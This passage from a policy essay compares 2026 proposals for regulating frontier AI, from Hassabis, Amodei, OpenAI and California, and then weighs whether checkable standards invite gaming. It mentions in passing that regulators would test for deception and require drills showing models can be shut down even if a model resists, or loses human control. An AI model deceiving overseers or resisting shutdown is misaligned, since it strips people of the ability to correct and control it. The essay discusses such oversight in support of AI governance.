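Hassabis models the proposed body on Finra, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, most of its board would be independent, and it would test for cyber, biological and deception risks. Laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily. Passing would become compulsory after the tests had proved "effective and robust," but Hassabis does not say who would decide when they had.

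An advantage of that order is that by the time the test became compulsory, the body would have scored many models and would know whether any could pass. Finra publishes the pass mark for its main brokers' exam, 72 percent, and people pass it every day. An AI body could also publish a pass mark once it had data. During the voluntary stage, though, dangerous models could still reach the market. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that under voluntary compliance the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard."

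Amodei's plan has more force. Governments could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but they would have to follow a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A separate power would cover models that reached a given level of ability without the matching safeguards (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, says the agency could use this power even when a model posed no imminent danger.

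The November plan goes beyond what Anthropic wanted in June, when it published a framework that offered lawmakers several ways to limit an agency's power (Anthropic, 2026). Under one of them, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if a developer had skipped a required report, the outside evaluation was inadequate, or the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would therefore stay on sale if a proper evaluation was inconclusive. Under the November plan, a model might be blocked solely because its developer could not show that it had the required safeguards. That depends on the burden of proof, which the published principles do not specify.

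OpenAI had taken a milder position in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, and that most of what the system needed to work, including definitions of its thresholds, did not exist yet.

Amodei intends his plan to slow development until safety catches up, so for him a period in which no model passes is partly the purpose. He writes that careful choices cannot reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small." Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that this is possible without many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. If Lifland is right and the agency adopted "very small" as its standard, the plan would amount to a ban lasting years, which Amodei opposes. If the agency accepted more risk, models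 could pass, but people who share Lifland's view would consider them unsafe. Some members of Congress would prefer an explicit ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

One easily defined rule in Amodei's plan would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Any developer can wait 90 days, so the rule can be met. Checking it is harder, because the company could still use the model for safety research during that time, and the same work can often count as either safety research or work on a successor.

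California's report, which the governor's office promoted on November 18, came from a state agency and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state should set baseline standards instead of relying, as SB 53 does, on promises that companies write themselves. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

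Under the report's proposal, the state could order an emergency shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. It would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026. For the ordinary standards, however, the company would have to prove that it complied. Wiblin explains this arrangement with approval in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. If the company could not prove compliance, a court could forbid further model development until it did. An unverifiable baseline standard would therefore halt every company that the state took to court, so the wording of the standards matters more than the shutdown power, which has received most of the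 attention.

Several of the report's other recommendations are easy to check. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and show that they could shut their models down, even if a model resisted. An inspector can time a shutdown drill. The state could also cap the share of computing power that a company uses for AI that does AI research. Wiblin warns that the law must define this research so that companies cannot escape the cap by relabeling it. He also doubts that there are enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

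None of this is law. Legislators return on December 7, and Wiblin notes that an ordinary bill passed next year would not take effect until January 2028. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, endorsed the standards and the shutdown authority but did not mention the cap.

Any of the three plans could include a rule for cases where no model passes. The rule could require the agency to state, for each requirement it sets, whether any existing model meets it and what evidence would show that a model does. If no model had passed after a year, the question could go back to the legislature, which would either relax the requirement or vote openly for a ban.

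### What the tests leave out

Critics of checkable standards argue that companies will work on whatever the test measures and neglect the rest. A Chinese developer, for example, has to get its answers about national heroes right but faces no test on nerve agents. Staff time spent on the first cannot go to the second, and the certificate may persuade customers and officials that both have been dealt with. On this view, a vague duty to be safe is better than a precise one because a company under a vague duty can never be sure it has done enough.

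In the early 2000s the government told ambulance services in England to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that one service had recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. Some services had altered their records, so patients reached in nine minutes were more common than those records showed.

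The government also set strict targets for hospital waiting times. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which enforced such targets less harshly, and found that English waiting times fell. They found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting unmeasured work or harming patients. Targets distort behavior, sometimes to the point of fraud, but they can still do a lot of good.

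Defenders of checkable standards add that a vague duty does not make anyone measure the right thing, because the official or court that decides will also look at whatever evidence is easiest to get, without telling the company in advance. A regulator can reduce the distortion by keeping some test questions secret, changing them often and adding tests for new dangers. It can also treat the test as a minimum. Amodei and Anthropic say that passing should not protect a company from lawsuits, which would leave developers a financial reason to care about dangers the test misses.

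These replies are convincing for harms that happen often. Researchers could tell whether English hospitals were neglecting patients because they had records of what happened to those patients, and a regulator could notice if fraud rose while scores improved. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a test could become a worse measure of the real danger for years without anyone noticing. Lawsuits are also a weaker incentive here, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a large enough disaster would cost far more.
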